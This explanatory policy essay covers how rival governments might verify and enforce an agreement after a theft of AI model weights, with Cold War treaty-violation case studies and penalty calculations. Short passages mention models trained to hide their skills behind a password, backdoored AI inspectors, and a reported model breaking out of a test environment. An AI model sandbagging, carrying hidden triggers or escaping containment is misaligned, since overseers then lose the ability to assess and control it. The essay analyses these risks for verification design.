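Much of the research on verification is about how to check whether a state is training new models. Under an agreement about stolen weights, inspectors would also have to establish which model a computer is running. *notes on software based compute usage verification* acknowledges that proof that a computer is only running a finished model gives little reassurance if the model is already dangerous.

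The two governments could partly avoid the problem by having inspectors check whether sites use only declared models, without asking whether any of them is the stolen one. Each state would declare its models by submitting their hashes, and re-running a declared site's computations would show whether it had used any others. The stolen copy could be listed under a neutral name, and the victim wouldn't have to supply a reference for comparison. A hash matches only an exact copy, however, so the state would have to declare a new version whenever it trained the model further.

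Inspectors checking a ban on building successors from foreign weights would also have to find out where a model came from. Comparing its weights with the original's would require both files. Harack and colleagues proposed a neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. Each state would submit its files in encrypted form, and an agreed program would compare them and release only the result. In *AI Verification*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Harack (2026) presented such tools as a way to make rules credible without making states or companies expose their secrets.

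The victim would need to supply only the version that the other state already has, which limits its risk. If it didn't know which version the hackers took, however, it might submit a newer one and give the thief a better target. Criminals or a third country could also attack the neutral centre. The stealing state may have trained its copy further on military data, which it would worry about exposing.

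A test can also be a way of spying. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result could reveal a weakness in the other country's forces. The inspected state would therefore want to read every test before allowing it, but it could then prepare its model to pass. Experts from neutral countries could examine secret tests on behalf of both sides, and each side could keep the right to refuse a test. Refusing a plainly harmless one would look suspicious. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

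Inspectors could question a suspected copy without exchanging weights, but the output tests described earlier miss most related models. The inspected state would also learn the questions, including any that the laboratory had planted answers for, and could train the model to answer them differently next time.

Tests of a model's ability have a similar weakness. A state could train a model to hide its best skills unless the user enters a password. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model falls outside the agreement.

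IFP, an American research organisation, has suggested using AI inspectors. A trusted AI system would examine the other state's files, report only whether it had found a breach, and then have its memory of them erased. That could protect secrets better than using a human inspector, who can't forget them. But researchers have planted hidden instructions in AI models through training data, so each government would need to be sure that the inspector contained none.

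### Cost and preparation time

Inspections would probably be affordable. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated the cost of inspecting data centres that train large models. The direct costs, including interruptions to the sites' work, were similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear inspections. Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

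Baker's optimism depended on governments first developing reasonably cheap ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems had replaced a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they extended inspections to long-range ones. A country that waited until after a theft would have to negotiate its first AI inspections during a dispute.

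Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Developing devices outside the chips might take only several months of concentrated work. Cankaya and colleagues thought a demonstration version of their network device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Producing reliable equipment for every large data centre in two rival countries would take much longer. The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumed strong political support for cooperation, which the two governments might not have after a theft.

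Technical verification of AI was still at an early stage in 2026. IFP reported that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide worked on it. Most of the promising ideas had not become working prototypes, partly because the equipment is expensive. A single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP recommended that the US government and industry build shared test sites and a complete verifiable data centre. It also recommended competitions that reward teams for cheating without being caught, because a verification system has to work against dishonest operators.

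Governments would have to start this work before a theft for it to be ready while the stolen model still had a lead. During the first weeks, inspectors would have to rely on lists of sites, satellite images, chip counts and cameras. They could also ask an operator to switch off any chips whose work they couldn't check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the most reliable last resort, and confirming that a rack has no power is far easier than finding out what it is computing. The stealing state might agree to run its copy on one small declared installation and keep the surrounding racks off.

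The victim's intelligence agencies would have to look for copies at undeclared sites. IFP expects those agencies to play a large part in checking any agreement that governments reach before the technology is ready. If the agencies found a hidden copy, demanding an inspection could expose their source.

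## Would both governments accept such an agreement, and what if one broke it?

A government will sign a monitoring agreement only if it expects to be better off with one. The state that stole the model can already use it however it likes, so it needs a reason to accept limits. The victim state also needs a reason to negotiate with the state that stole from it and to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

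### What could move the stealing state

Relief from chip controls is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that tighter controls could raise that to well over 100 times, so even a promise not to tighten the controls would be worth something to Beijing. After new American restrictions in November 2026, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the French bank Natixis said that China needed to "stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

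Letting China buy more of the chips it can already get would achieve little. According to Reuters, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip available to China under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. Rented computing power would be a better offer. Chinese developers want access to overseas data centres, and if China broke the agreement, Washington could cut off that access within a day, whereas it couldn't take back chips already sold.

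Either kind of relief would help China train its next models, and other governments might conclude that stealing a model is a way to get chips. The president may also be unable to deliver the relief. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling that they would push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

Beijing might also worry about losing control of the copy, because its engineers would be running a system they didn't train, without the original developer's records of how it misbehaves. Chinese developers have had trouble with their own models too. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. The risk of losing control gives Beijing a good reason to guard the copy and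 accept warnings about its faults, but a weaker reason to admit inspectors, because China can take the same precautions without them.

Fear of sabotage might also persuade China to declare where it runs the copy in return for a promise not to sabotage the site. But it might just as easily lead China to hide spare copies.

### China's draft export rules

China would gain more from a mutual ban on stealing weights if it had closed models of its own to protect, and it increasingly does. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies. According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It would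 also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson.

Leading models would need an export licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the requirement would apply to a model that passes any one of these thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation in training
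- at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another name for weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the second threshold. The licence would cover the weights and much of what developers keep private even when they publish a model, including source code and training methods. The ministries allowed a month for comments, but exporters had to start registering transfers immediately.

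China's commerce ministry said it wanted to stop non-state actors from using the technology against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. American officials give much the same reason for keeping their most capable hacking models closed. The draft curbs would exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler procedures for open-source exports, so they don't end China's policy of openness. Some developers are becoming more cautious anyway. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks Asia-Pacific hacking, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly views such abilities as "strategic assets".

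The draft restricts what Chinese companies send abroad but wouldn't stop a foreign spy from copying a model. An American promise not to steal closed Chinese weights would address that risk. For now, that promise is worth less to China than a matching Chinese promise would be to the United States, because Chinese models trail American ones and American agencies therefore have less to gain from stealing them. The promise will be worth more to China if Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed.

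### What the victim would have to accept

The victim's best reason to negotiate is that it can't get the copy back. If it refuses, the other state remains free to share the model and train a successor on it. But any benefit the victim offers in return for restraint rewards the theft. It could limit that reward by offering only things it can easily give, such as silence, safety warnings and the mutual ban, and saving chip relief for concessions that go beyond the stolen copy, such as inspections of the most capable models that China trained itself.

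Opening American data centres to inspection would be harder to accept. Companies would fear for their trade secrets, and monitoring equipment can give hackers new ways in. IFP acknowledges that making a data centre fully verifiable conflicts to some degree with securing it to SL5, and it recommends building separate facilities for each. An agreement that exempted the secure facility would leave out the place Beijing most wanted to inspect. But a government that had just had one model stolen would be reluctant to install monitoring equipment around the others.

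Some Americans would prefer to delay negotiating until the United States is in a stronger position. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, and that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also benefit commercially from those measures. A weight theft would wipe out much of the lead this strategy depends on. A longer lead would also make stealing American models more attractive, since each theft would save China more time.

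### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk". Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

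Trump was more flexible after the meeting. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also announced some "joint guardrails". Trump could accept a bilateral agreement about particular models without contradicting himself, because it would not be global regulation. He might agree to guard certain weights and ban their transfer. Limits on American training runs, or Chinese inspectors in American data centres, would be much harder to reconcile with his position.

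Neither government has publicly accepted a binding limit on any model. Even their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions rests largely on Bessent's account, and no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without an agreed text, either government could later dispute what it had promised.

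### Sceptics and advocates

Kyle Chan of Brookings called a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. A deal over one stolen model would require much less, and a theft would give both governments a specific problem to solve. But Chan also thought Trump felt free to approve AI talks because he was confident of the American lead. A theft could destroy that confidence and make him less willing to compromise.

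Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say the law would make American companies mostly obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also consider AI almost impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing attack. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

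Their argument is strongest against a broad treaty that slows the leading country. It is weaker after a theft, because chip controls can't remove a model that China already has and a narrow agreement need not slow American training. Arms control with a distrusted rival has also worked for a time. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to check each other's compliance. Unequal enforcement remains a serious concern, because American employees, courts and newspapers would be more likely to expose a secret American breach than their Chinese counterparts would be to expose a Chinese one.

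IFP wants the United States to prepare verification tools before deciding whether to use them. It recommends that American and Chinese officials use their new AI dialogue to discuss which tools each would accept, and whether the two governments or a third party should do the auditing. One sample rule for its proposed cheating competition forbids running particular weights or small variations of them, which is very close to the rule negotiators would need for a stolen model.

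The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, wants governments to prepare because it fears human extinction. A government that doesn't share this fear has little reason to accept the treaty, but it could still use many of the treaty's monitoring tools for a narrower purpose.

Dodge and Hochberg's history is the strongest reply to both groups of advocates. The other signatories of the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond, and better monitoring tools would not have solved that problem. Such tools are still worth building, because a government is unlikely to persuade others to act on a breach it can't detect. But an agreement also has to settle what happens after a breach is detected.

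### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, to make it harder for either side to build a nationwide defence around them. In mid-1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

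Washington raised the matter that year in the private commission the treaty had created for such disputes, and publicly accused Moscow in January 1984. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped modernising them. In September 1987 it let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site, and the next month it suspended construction.

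The United States applied its most effective pressure in 1988, when it said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar remained. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty. He said it had taken the country's leaders some time to learn the whole truth.

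The violation was relatively easy to prove, since anyone with a good satellite could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. The delay did little harm, because the radar took years to build and never entered service. The penalty mattered because Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted the new treaty. His predecessors might have gone on denying the violation.

### The Russian missile

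The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. According to the United States, Russia later developed a banned missile, the 9M729, by splitting its tests into two kinds that could each pass as legal. Russia first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

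American officials raised their concerns privately with Moscow in May 2013. The New York Times reported them in January 2014, and the State Department accused Russia publicly that July. Washington released few details because it wanted to protect its sources, and Moscow said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. Washington published the missile's Russian name only in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted its range was legal. It also accused the United States of violations, including installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

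Washington did little to penalise Russia in the meantime. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the programme, at least ten months after reports that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding of a violation a year later. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container to journalists and foreign officers and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but they could not verify that figure by looking at the display. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the next month and left the treaty on 2 August. Russia kept the missile, and the United States tested its own ground-launched missile 16 days after leaving.

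| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First private complaint | 1983 | May 2013 |
| Public accusation | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| First significant penalty | 1988: no new nuclear treaty while the radar remains | December 2017: export restrictions on two companies |
| End of the dispute | October 1989: Moscow admits the violation | August 2019: Washington leaves the treaty |
| Total time | About six years | About six years |

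A stolen American model might keep its lead over Chinese ones for six to eight months, and each dispute lasted about ten times that long. A breach involving stolen weights would probably resemble the missile case more closely, because the best evidence would be secret, the accused state could describe the activity as something legal, and it would gain from the breach while diplomats argued.

### Penalties agreed in advance

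Withdrawal would be too slow a response, and perhaps too drastic. Both Cold War treaties required six months' notice. If a treaty has no procedure of its own, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires three months' notice before a state suspends or ends it over a breach, except in urgent cases. Either period would use up much of the stolen model's lead. Withdrawal would also release the stealing state from its promise not to pass the weights on. It would be better if the victim suspended only its own concessions and the ban on transfer stayed in force during any dispute.

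The two governments could agree on penalties when they sign. For example, the accused state might have five days to answer a question and another five to admit inspectors or switch off the chips in dispute. If it did neither, the victim could suspend licences for rented computing power on the eleventh day. If the United States refused an inspection, China could suspend its mineral exports under the same timetable. Each penalty works only if the government imposing it has already granted something the other wants to keep, such as access to chips.

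A refusal to answer or to admit inspectors should trigger the penalty, because both governments can see when that happens. If the penalty depended on proof of the breach, the victim might have to expose a spy, and the two sides could argue about the evidence for years, as they did over the missile. The penalty should end once inspectors enter. A limit on the number of inspections would discourage frivolous demands. The arrangement would still fail if the accused state cleared the site before inspectors arrived.

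The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty of this kind. A party that accused Iran of a serious breach could bring back UN sanctions within about 30 days, and no veto could stop it. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in July 2019, a year after the United States had left the agreement, but Britain, France and Germany hesitated for six years before using the mechanism in August 2025. Sanctions returned a month later, as planned. A first penalty that starts automatically unless both sides agree to delay it would leave less room for such hesitation.

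Fast penalties are most useful when detection is reliable. Suppose a secret breach is worth 10 units a month and the stolen model stays valuable for seven months, so an undetected breach is worth 70. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how large a penalty would have to be to make a breach a net loss on average, depending on the chance of detection and how soon the response ends the breach.

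| Chance of detection | Breach ends after one month | Breach ends after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 290 | 330 |
| 50 per cent | 80 | 120 |
| 80 per cent | 28 | 68 |

With an 80 per cent chance of detection, a fast response cuts the penalty needed to deter a breach by more than half. With a 20 per cent chance, the penalty must be more than four times the value of the breach however fast the response is, and few governments would agree to that in advance. Automatic penalties would therefore suit large data centres and training runs, which inspectors have a fair chance of checking. They would do much less to stop a hacking unit from running the model on a few hidden racks.
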